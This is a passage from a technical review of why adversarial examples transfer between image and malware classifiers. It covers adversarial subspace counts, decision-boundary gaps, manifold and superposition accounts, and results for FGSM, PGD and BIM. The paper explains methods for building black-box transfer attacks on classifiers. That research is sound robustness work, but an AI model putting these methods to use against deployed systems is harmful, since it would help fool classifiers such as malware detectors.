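The formula also applies only to Euclidean budgets, whereas FGSM and PGD usually limit the change to each pixel. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) adapted the method using Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular. For four pixels, such a matrix gives four perpendicular perturbations, each matching the gradient's sign at three pixels and opposing it at one. If the gradient's entries are equally large, each perturbation raises the loss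 half as much as FGSM does.

### The counts for digit and malware classifiers

Since γ is unknown for a real network, Tramèr and colleagues tried several values for each image and kept the one that produced the most successful perturbations. They tested every perturbation on the surrogate and then on the target, so they counted actual mistakes, not just those predicted by the linear approximation. They limited each perturbation to a Euclidean length of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly over a digit image. In the fully connected pair, the surrogate was shallower than the target.

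| MNIST networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Of these, directions that fool the target | Transfer rate of a single direction | Random points fooling the surrogate | Random points fooling the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 69% | 80% | 63% |

The target shared 56% of the surrogate's adversarial directions in the fully connected pair but only 15% in the convolutional pair. An attacker who needs only one working direction does much better than you would expect from these percentages, because the method's best single direction stays close to the gradient, while most of the counted directions are far from it. The most vulnerable images had over 200 adversarial directions on the fully connected surrogate.

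The last two columns give success rates for random points of length 5 in the space spanned by the perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues took the high rates as evidence that this space is densely adversarial. They do not specify how they drew the points, and the rates depend heavily on the method. If they had drawn directions evenly from the whole space, half would have pointed away from the gradient and, to first order, lowered the loss. Rates of 80% and 99% suggest that they mixed the perturbations using positive weights. With 44 perturbations and random weights between 0 and 1, such a mixture has a cosine of about 0.87 with the gradient, compared with 0.15 for each perturbation alone. Most random points would then be close to an ordinary gradient step and reveal little about the other dimensions.

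Other search methods gave very different counts for the same task. One method, which stayed within the region around the image where the network is exactly linear, found 2.58 perpendicular directions on average. Of these, an average of 0.45 fooled the target, and for 70% of images none did. For the DREBIN malware data, Tramèr and colleagues split the most influential app features into separate groups of at most ten and changed one group at a time. On average, changes to 42 groups fooled the surrogate, and 22 of those also fooled the target. Changing ten random features caused no more errors than changing nothing.

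### Clipping and a newer count

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, object that the perturbations Tramèr and colleagues counted were not perpendicular. After building each perturbation, Tramèr's team clipped the pixels to the valid range, which can change the perturbation's direction. For example, suppose two perturbations change a pair of black pixels, each with value 0, by (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.3). These changes are perpendicular, but a black pixel can't become darker, so clipping turns the second change into (0, 0.3) and reduces the angle to 72°. Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images and found no perpendicular pairs.

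The perturbations might still span 44 dimensions, since vectors can be linearly independent without being perpendicular. But the lemma no longer limits their number, because vectors at acute angles to one another can all lie closer to the gradient than perpendicular ones can.

Paiton and colleagues avoided clipping by keeping every perturbed image within the valid pixel range during the search. They searched for the shortest perturbation that fooled the network, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. They stopped at 50 directions and reached this limit for all 100 CIFAR-10 images they tested. On MNIST they found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of images, although they used different networks from Tramèr's team.

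This search does not limit the length of the perturbations, so it found 50 directions even on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The models differ more in the lengths of the perturbations than in their number. Changes of length 0.25 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 95.25% to 1.91% along the first (shortest) direction and to 10.48% along the tenth. Under the same changes, the adversarially trained network kept 79.93% accuracy along the first direction and its full clean accuracy, 90.83%, along the tenth. Ordinary networks therefore have many vulnerable directions, but Paiton and colleagues did not test whether the same directions fool other models.

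### Distances between decision boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the gap between two models' decision boundaries along a given direction. They moved from an image in that direction, recorded the distance at which each model changed its answer, and took the difference between the two distances. They used three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input that the model put in another class.

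For most pairs of models and in all three directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. In the adversarial direction, the average distance from an image to a neural network's boundary was 1.64, and the average gap between that boundary and another network's was 0.32. A perturbation of about 1.96, well within the budget of 5, would therefore typically fool both networks. Support vector machines (SVMs) were an exception when used as surrogates, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to training a separate SVM for each digit.

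The count of 44 also looks high given these distances. If the loss were linear, a budget of 5 and a distance of 1.64 would give about nine perpendicular directions. The two figures need not agree, because they come from different networks and because images very close to the boundary raise the average count disproportionately. Clipping may also have contributed to the difference.

Adversarial training of the target increased the average gap from 0.32 to 0.63. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training moves the boundary too little to prevent transfer, but this may not hold for later training methods. In tests by Paiton and colleagues, changes of length 0.5 along the shortest direction fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on every image, while the adversarially trained one kept 65.4% accuracy.

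### Does higher dimension make sharing likelier?

Two randomly placed linear subspaces of dimensions a and b, in a space of dimension d, generally share a + b − d dimensions, or only the origin if this is zero or less. For example, two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space share a line because 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Tramèr and colleagues argued that higher-dimensional adversarial subspaces are more likely to intersect significantly, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) repeats this argument. For randomly placed linear subspaces, the argument fails at the dimensions Tramèr and colleagues measured, because two 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space generally meet only at the origin. Two subspaces of equal dimension would each need at least 393 dimensions before they had to overlap beyond the origin.

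Transfer doesn't require exact intersection, because a perturbation only has to point roughly along the target's gradient. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) shows that a random k-dimensional subspace usually contains a direction whose cosine with a given gradient is about √(k/d), which is 0.24 for k = 44 and d = 784. A cosine of 0.15 was enough in the first row of the earlier table, so even a random subspace of this dimension would probably contain a perturbation that fools the target. A higher-dimensional subspace usually contains a direction closer to the gradient, but an attacker without the target's gradient wouldn't know which perturbation to choose.

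An attacker who tries the surrogate's own directions will almost never succeed if those directions are unrelated to the target. The cosine between a random direction and the target's gradient is typically about 1/√784, or 0.036. Reaching the 0.15 needed to fool the target takes a deviation more than four times the usual size, which happens roughly once in 75,000 attempts. Fewer than 0.001 of 44 unrelated directions would therefore be expected to fool the target, but 24.87 of the surrogate's 44 directions did so in the experiment. The exact odds depend on the invented values in the table, but a gap this large points to alignment between the models and not just to high dimension.

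Models can also share many adversarial directions even if their gradients aren't aligned. Hooda and colleagues extended the lemma to models that read separate parts of the input and therefore have perpendicular gradients. They used this to design a detector of AI-generated images in which each model reads different frequencies. If two such models are equally sensitive, the largest set of perpendicular perturbations that fool both is about half the size of the set for one model, or 22 instead of 44 in the example.

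The same reasoning covers other degrees of alignment. A perturbation that raises both losses by γ must raise their sum by 2γ. If the gradients are equally long and have cosine similarity R, the gradient of the sum has a squared length of 2‖g‖²(1 + R). Applying the lemma to the sum gives a maximum of (1 + R)/2 times the original count. At R = 0, the maximum is half the original count, but finding these shared directions requires both gradients. An attacker who follows only the surrogate's gradient doesn't raise the target's loss to first order. Tramèr and colleagues measured how many of the surrogate's directions transferred, not the largest number that the two models could share.

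Counting dimensions also matters less when the whole adversarial region is considered. For a linear model, this region contains every perturbation within the budget that raises the loss by at least γ. Like a slice of a ball, it has as many dimensions as the space around it, here the input space, so two of these regions can overlap even if each fills little of that space. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measures the share of all directions that lower every model's confidence. For two models with perpendicular gradients, this share is a quarter. Most of these directions have only a tiny effect, so a large share does not guarantee successful attacks within a small budget.

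Some studies compare subspaces by their principal angles. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, and the next is the angle between the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives conditions under which the most sensitive subspaces of two models nearly coincide. A random direction from the surrogate's subspace has a large average effect on the target if the subspaces overlap closely and the target is sensitive throughout its own subspace, so alignment and sensitivity both matter, as they do for a single direction.

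Measurements of actual overlap are mixed. Liu and Canu (2024), in *The Data-Driven Transferable Adversarial Space*, learned an adversarial space from one network that also worked on others. But *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) found weak transfer among networks used to predict brain responses, especially those without robust training. The two studies used different tasks and attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other. The ensemble study that adapted the count to sign perturbations gives more direct evidence about alignment. It found that training the ensemble's members to have misaligned gradients left the ensemble with fewer adversarial directions.

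### A shared direction from the data

Two models may be vulnerable in the same direction because the data make that direction useful for classification. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a perturbation that requires no surrogate model. They computed the average image of each of two classes, then shifted every test image in the direction from its own class's average to the other's.

Their theorem covers classifiers of the form f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ turns the image into features and the sign of f gives the class. In a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer. The theorem has two main conditions. First, the weights w must point at least partly along the difference between the class averages in feature space. Second, shifting an image along the difference between the class averages in pixel space must shift its features mostly along the feature-space difference, and far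 enough to cross the boundary. If both hold, the shift fools the classifier with a probability above zero.

The proof underestimates how much movement in feature space perpendicular to the difference in class averages can interfere. Let Δ be the cosine between w and that difference. The proof assumes that w can have a cosine of at most 1 − Δ with a perpendicular direction, but the correct limit is √(1 − Δ²). At Δ = 0.55, the value for the paper's linear model, these limits are 0.45 and 0.84. The theorem therefore needs a stricter condition than the published one, but this does not affect the experimental results.

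They trained four models to distinguish 3s from 7s and shifted the test images by a Euclidean length of 4.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The convolutional network did not meet the theorem's published condition and was the hardest to fool. On DREBIN, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. Class averages can therefore explain some transfer between quite different models, though less for the convolutional network.

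### Two vulnerable models without transfer

Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a case where adversarial examples do not transfer between two accurate and vulnerable models. On unaltered images of 3s and 7s, attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in each image, allowing negative values, so that the two pixels had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s.

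The product of the two center pixels identifies the digit perfectly. Neither pixel is informative alone, so a linear model can't use them and still relies on the digit's shape. A quadratic model can multiply the pixels and learns to rely on their product. Both models remained easy to fool. A standard gradient attack fooled the linear model, and a change to the center pixels fooled the quadratic one. (The paper describes this change as "flipping the sign of the two center pixels", but flipping both would leave their product unchanged, so the attack must flip only one.) Neither attack transferred to the other model, but combining them fooled both.

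The example shows that two accurate but vulnerable models need not be vulnerable to attacks transferred from each other. It also illustrates how models can share adversarial examples that an attacker would not find using only one of them. The dataset is artificial, though, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset has the same property.

### The manifold attack model

In *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Chen and Liu explain transfer by the shape of the data. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Under this assumption, most small perturbations move an image off the surface, into regions where the models had no training data.

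In their model, a classifier's output is the product of two functions. The first is positive near one class and negative near the other. The second measures closeness to the learned surface as (r − s)/(r + s), where s is the distance from the surface and r is a fixed radius. It is 1 on the surface, 0 at distance r and negative beyond that, so moving an image farther than r from the surface reverses the classifier's answer.

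Suppose r = 2 and an attacker moves an image 3 units straight off the surface. The second function changes from 1 to −0.2. If the target's first function falls from 1 to 0.6, its output changes from 1 to −0.12. A surrogate that had learned the wrong label for this image might go from −1 to 0.12. Both outputs change sign, even though the surrogate's original label was wrong. Chen and Liu prove that if the two models have the same second function, every adversarial example for the surrogate transfers, provided the original image belongs to a region the surrogate has learned to classify, correctly or incorrectly. This would explain how Papernot and colleagues' inaccurate surrogates could produce effective attacks.

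This proof depends mainly on the assumption that both models have the same second function. Chen and Liu show that transfer can fail if each model's answer instead stays the same when an image moves straight off the regions that model has learned. Whether adversarial examples exist also depends on curvature. An image can move straight off a gently curved surface until it is farther than r from every part of it. If the surface is tightly folded, moving away from one fold may bring the image closer to another, so it never gets far enough away to change the classifier's answer.

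Under the model, if natural digits lay on a flat 14-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional image space, two networks with the same second function would share all 770 directions perpendicular to it, as long as the budget exceeded r. Tramèr and colleagues found far fewer shared directions, so real networks evidently do not respond equally to all directions off the surface.

Chen and Liu extended part of their theory to ReLU networks, but for these they could guarantee only that the attack reduces the target's confidence. Their one experiment trained a small network on two clusters of points lying on a plane in three-dimensional space. The network's score fell as points moved away from the plane, as they had assumed, but they did not test whether adversarial examples transferred to another network.

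## Experiments on features stored in too few dimensions

Tramèr and colleagues' class-average shift reduced the accuracy of four different models, which suggests that models share weaknesses because they learn from the same data. One explanation is that different networks learn the same predictive but fragile patterns. A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a hidden layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can change one through the others. In toy networks, this overlap is enough to create adversarial examples, which transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly. The evidence from trained image classifiers is weaker and mostly concerns vulnerability rather than transfer.

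### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible.

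Suppose ear shape has an average of 0.6, which an attacker can lower only to 0.4, and a faint texture has an average of 0.8, which an attacker can lower to −0.5. The texture is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so nothing in it keeps a network from using the texture. A second network trained on the same task will probably use the texture too, and a perturbation that reverses it will then fool both, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer.

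Ilyas et al. (2019) tested whether perturbations contain useful features by training a network on images that look mislabelled. They altered each training image slightly until an existing network classified it as something else, then used that class as its new label. In one version the new class followed a fixed rule, so every dog might be labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible content of these images would call ordinary dogs frogs. But the new network labelled 43.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, a result quoted in Nakkiran (2019), *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Random guessing would get 10%, so the network must have learned something general from the perturbations.

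In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, even when its architecture differed from that network's.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran's reply shows that attacks can also exploit weaknesses peculiar to one network. The attack starts from PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class t, but uses ten other networks as well. At each step it moves the image in the direction

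−(∇ₓL(f, x, t) + average of ∇ₓL(fᵢ, x, y))

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards class t, and the second keeps the other networks fᵢ on the correct class y. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 not used in the attack, then repeated the relabelling experiment with these images.

| Budget | Attack | Attacked network gives class t | New network gives class t | Clean accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
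|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| 8/255 per pixel | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Euclidean length 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Euclidean length 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8% are below chance because those networks learned to associate the visible content with its wrong labels. On clean images, they gave the shifted label more than 70% of the time.

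Nakkiran suggests that the loss gradient has a component along the surface of natural images, which contains patterns of the target class, and a random component off the surface. PGD follows both, while the new attack is designed to cancel the component along the surface. Nakkiran's account is nearly the reverse of Chen and Liu's manifold model, in which moving off the surface makes an attack transfer. Both could be partly right if networks respond similarly to some directions off the surface but not others.

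Adversarial examples can arise without fragile patterns in the data. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task, but after the network had fitted almost all the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 made it misclassify nearly every test image.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and never claimed that non-robust features cause every adversarial example. They point out that a new network also learned nothing useful from the examples that failed to transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. Their definition of non-robust features is more open to dispute. Nakkiran considers it empty because it implies that every dataset has non-robust features, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether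 these features are really useful.

### How an attacker exploits overlap

The superposition account assumes that each feature i has a direction vᵢ in a hidden layer, and that the layer's activations h are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is (aᵢ). The network reads feature j by taking the product of vⱼ with h:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

This assumes that the vectors have length 1. If they are perpendicular, the sum is zero and each reading is exact. But a layer with m units can represent at most m perpendicular directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that a standard ResNet-18 reads 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 units.

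The simplest symmetrical case has three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so setting the first feature to 1 gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features. If the next step sets negative readings to zero, as a ReLU does, this interference disappears. The network can therefore store three features in two dimensions with little error if they are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

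An attacker can activate features in combinations that rarely occur naturally. Suppose the first feature is active at 1 and the attacker can change each feature by 0.25. If the vectors were perpendicular, the attacker could reduce the first feature's reading only by lowering that feature, which would bring it to 0.75. With the overlap, raising the other two features lowers the reading by a further 0.125 each, to 0.5, which doubles the sign attack's effect. Under a Euclidean budget, the effect grows by a smaller factor of √1.5, or about 1.22. For k unit vectors spread evenly over m dimensions, this factor is √(k/m).

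*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed a link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. It found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. It also suggested that adversarial examples may transfer because correlations in the data determine how every network arranges its features.

However, overlap causes no errors in the 120° arrangement if the network chooses the feature with the highest reading. Each reading equals 1.5aᵢ − 0.5(a₁ + a₂ + a₃), so the readings have the same order as the features. An attacker needs uneven overlap to change the answer without changing which feature is largest.

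For example, two models might both store class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). Model A stores class 3 at (0.71, −0.71), and model B stores it at (−0.71, 0.71). An input contains evidence of 0.5 for class 1, 0.6 for class 2 and none for class 3, so the correct answer is class 2. The attacker adds 0.1 of evidence for class 3.

| Model and input | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Class 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
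| A, before the attack | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| A, after the attack | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| B, before the attack | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| B, after the attack | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The attack makes model A choose class 1 but makes model B favour the correct class more strongly. Both models store three classes in two dimensions, so the amount of compression does not explain the difference. If a third model used A's vectors, all rotated by the same angle, their dot products would be unchanged and the attack would transfer to it perfectly.

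### A toy classifier with controlled overlap

Stevinson and colleagues built a task of this kind in work revised for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The input has one block of numbers for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class whose block has the largest sum. Each number is zero with a set probability, which controls sparsity, and is otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input linearly into m hidden units and computes a score for each class from them. It reached over 95% accuracy. They could recompute the correct answer after any perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

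For a Euclidean budget, the perturbation that most raises the score of class t over class s is proportional to Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ), where W is the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layer, and wₜ and wₛ are the vectors used to compute the two classes' scores from that layer. The perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this direction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. In a linear network, every loss gradient is a weighted mixture of such directions, so PGD could hardly have found a very different one.

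The more informative experiment varied the number of classes at two hidden widths. These are accuracies under attack with a budget of 0.2:

| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robustness falls steeply as more classes share the same feature space. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, so the errors at that ratio probably include mistakes on unperturbed inputs. Adding classes also makes the task harder, which may account for part of the decline. In another test, one class vector was forced to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not affect that class's inputs.

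To study transfer, Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to be active together. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks and compared all 45 pairs. To calculate the similarity shown in the table, they took the cosines between class vectors within each network and correlated them across the two networks in a pair.

| How input features occur | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer rate |
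|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| In pairs | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| In a cycle linking all classes | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

Overlap alone therefore made networks vulnerable, but it didn't make attacks transfer between them. Transfer became common only when the data led different networks to arrange their features the same way. Changing the data could also have changed how easily each network is fooled, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of arrangement, but the increase in transfer from 5% to 98% is hard to attribute to that alone.

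### Sparsity and adversarial training

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a toy network that reconstructs its input instead of classifying it. The network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to recover all 100. They trained 30 versions, varying the share of features active in an input from 100% down to 10%. Sparser inputs let a network store more features per dimension, which they measured by the sum of the squared weights. (Their printed formula divides this sum by the number of features, but the measure requires dividing by the number of hidden units.)

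They attacked each network with a single gradient step whose Euclidean length was 10% of the average input's. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Varying the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so they looked for the same relationship in adversarially trained networks. At the same sparsity, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, it roughly halved the average overlap between features. These adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of features probably matters as well as their number.

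Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for real networks. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the hidden layers of ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training could make activations easier to reconstruct without reducing superposition.

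With the same tool, Gorton and Lewis found that clean images activated an average of 126 dictionary features in the last stage of the network, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. In the first layer, FGSM had the larger effect, raising the average from 36 to 46, while PGD raised it to 40. PGD evidently disturbs the network's late features much more than FGSM does. This could help transfer if the target network has similar late features, or hinder it if those features are specific to the surrogate, but they did not test their attacks on other networks.

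In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can also increase superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but calculated an effective number of features from each feature's share of the total activation. Two features with equal shares count as 2, while shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. In digit classifiers with one hidden layer, adversarial training reduced this number when the layer had 8 units and increased it when the layer had 512. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it cut the number by up to half in early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in late ones. The increase in late layers disappeared when they narrowed the network to a quarter of its width.

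These results show that more robust networks don't always store fewer features per dimension. They don't directly refute Gorton and Lewis, because the effective number of features gives little information about how those features overlap, and a wide network could add features in arrangements that don't make it more vulnerable.

### Overlap in trained image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. They inserted a narrow linear layer just before the outputs and trained the whole network from scratch, with five random seeds for each width. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed each class's score and compared these changes with the pattern predicted from the overlap between class vectors. They excluded the original class and the wrong class because the attack lowers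 the first score and raises the second by design. The CIFAR-10 results below are for PGD with a budget of 2/255.

| Width of the added layer | Correlation with predicted pattern | Average overlap | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

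The correlation fell in the same way on three other image datasets and with two other architectures. The highest correlations are partly a result of the setup, because all ten scores depend on only two numbers when the layer has two units.

The last column is evidence against the claim that overlap in this layer is the main source of vulnerability. Widening the layer removed four-fifths of the overlap but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. PGD fooled the networks on about 80% of the images they had classified correctly at width 2, and about 85% at width 10. Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with width, from 50.2% to 77.2%. That is reasonable, but the networks clearly have other weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, perhaps including overlap in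 earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition can cause vulnerability, not that it is the sole cause.

Networks trained from different seeds had very similar patterns of overlap, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. In the toy task, networks with similar patterns also had high transfer rates, but Stevinson and colleagues did not measure transfer between the image classifiers. The exception was a transformer pretrained on millions of images and fine-tuned to nearly 100% accuracy. Its class vectors were evenly spaced, but their order varied from run to run. If this layer governed transfer, attacks should transfer less well between these very accurate networks.

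A network can have overlapping features even without a narrow layer. Raising the transformer's weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variation in its final representation from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the actual and predicted attack patterns rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made small networks better surrogates, and a shared pattern of overlap might contribute to this effect. Testing this would require measuring transfer and overlap in the same networks.

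### Matching one network's features to another's

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, directly changed how similar two classifiers' features were. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on digits, forcing their weights to differ by set amounts. The distance between the weights had no effect on transfer. At every distance, a linear formula predicted one network's late features almost perfectly from the other's, accounting for 99.1% of the variance in one example.

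Adding a training penalty that made the features harder to predict from one another reduced the figure to 60.5% in another example. Transfer fell considerably for both FGSM and PGD, although the difference shrank at larger perturbation budgets. The networks averaged 95.4% accuracy on clean digits, compared with 94.5% for ordinary pairs. This is the strongest evidence from trained classifiers that shared features cause transfer, though it comes from small networks and an easy task.

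It also shows that two networks can have the same input gradients even if the angles between their features differ. This happens when one network's hidden features are a stretched or skewed version of the other's and its next layer reverses the distortion, so that both compute the same function from that point on. Rotating the whole arrangement, as in Stevinson and colleagues' proof, is only one way to get the same gradients.

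Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, tried to predict transfer between large ImageNet networks from their features alone. They used UMAP, which maps high-dimensional points into a few dimensions while keeping neighbours close together. They fitted the map to the surrogate's feature vectors and placed the target's vectors on the same map. They then measured the distance between the two sets as the largest gap between a point in either set and its nearest neighbour in the other, scaled so that 1 means the least overlap. They compared this distance with the outcome of FGSM attacks at ε = 0.03 on three datasets.

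The correlation between distance and average accuracy was about −0.56, which the paper interprets as more transfer between networks with more similar features. It is unclear whether the correlation supports this, because the paper first defines lower accuracy as a more successful attack but then treats high accuracy as success when interpreting the correlation. Under the first definition, the result would mean less transfer between similar networks. One surrogate and target pair had distances of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.22 on the three datasets. The attack reduced the target's accuracy by 10%, 11% and 7%, to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.74, so even this pair doesn't clearly show whether attacks transfer better between similar networks.

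The method also compares the networks' features unit by unit, padding shorter vectors with zeros to 2,048 entries. But the order of hidden units is arbitrary, so two copies of a network with their units in different orders could look quite different on the map, even though they compute the same function and share every adversarial example. Wiedeman and Wang's linear formula avoids this problem.

### What widening a layer should do

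Superposition gives a clear prediction about width only if the number of stored features stays fixed. For k evenly spread features in m units, the factor is √(k/m). With 100 features, it is 2.24 for 20 units, 1.41 for 50 and 1 for 100, so a wider target should be harder to fool. But if the 50-unit layer stores 250 features, the factor is 2.24, the same as for 100 features in 20 units. Stevinson and colleagues expect large models to behave somewhat like this, because they have more concepts to represent as well as more units.

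The toy classifier's results fit the prediction for a fixed number of features. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. But these were white-box attacks, and transfer also depends on whether the surrogate and target arrange their features alike. In image classifiers, the effect of widening the added layer on this similarity varied by dataset. The correlation between the overlap patterns of different seeds fell from 0.99 to 0.80 on CIFAR-10 but rose from 0.90 to 0.99 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A wider layer could therefore make a target less sensitive while making its weaknesses either more or less like the surrogate's.

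None of these experiments measured transfer between separate classifiers while changing only the width of a hidden layer. The closest is a test by Wiedeman and Wang on an autoencoder that splits into two parallel paths at its narrowest point. Making this bottleneck wider and deeper did not always reduce transfer between the paths significantly, but giving the paths more separate layers consistently helped at least one of them resist the attack. The attack targeted both paths at once, and the paths shared their other layers, so the result may not apply to separately trained surrogate and target models.

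## Experiments comparing one-step and iterative attacks

An iterative attack such as PGD usually fools the surrogate more often than FGSM does, but its examples don't always transfer better. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM examples transferred better between similar ImageNet networks. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that iterative examples transferred better for most pairs of networks, but usually worse when the surrogate was a VGG network and the target was not. The number and size of the steps explain part of the disagreement, though differences in the curvature of the two models' losses probably explain more.

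### Transfer between Inception networks

Kurakin's team compared four networks: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starts (A and B), an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the larger Inception v4. They used one network to make adversarial versions of 1,000 random test images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and then tested those images on the other networks.

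Besides FGSM and BIM, they tested an iterative least-likely-class attack. It picks the class that the surrogate considers least probable and takes small sign steps that lower the loss for that class. They still counted any wrong answer from the target as a transfer. These are the results from A to B:

| Attack | Error of surrogate A | Prefiltered transfer rate | Unfiltered error of target B |
|---|---|---|---|
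| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| BIM | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

FGSM leads BIM by ten points with prefiltering and by one point without it. A one-point lead is too small to mean much with 1,000 images. The filter also drops images whose clean versions the surrogate misclassifies.

The filtered sets differ in size, and their sizes can be roughly estimated. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies about 216 of 1,000 clean images. If those stay misclassified after every attack, the filter keeps about 434 FGSM images, 564 BIM images and 784 least-likely-class images. Multiplying these counts by the transfer rates gives about 243, 259 and 102 images that fool both networks, so BIM produces slightly more than FGSM despite its lower transfer rate.

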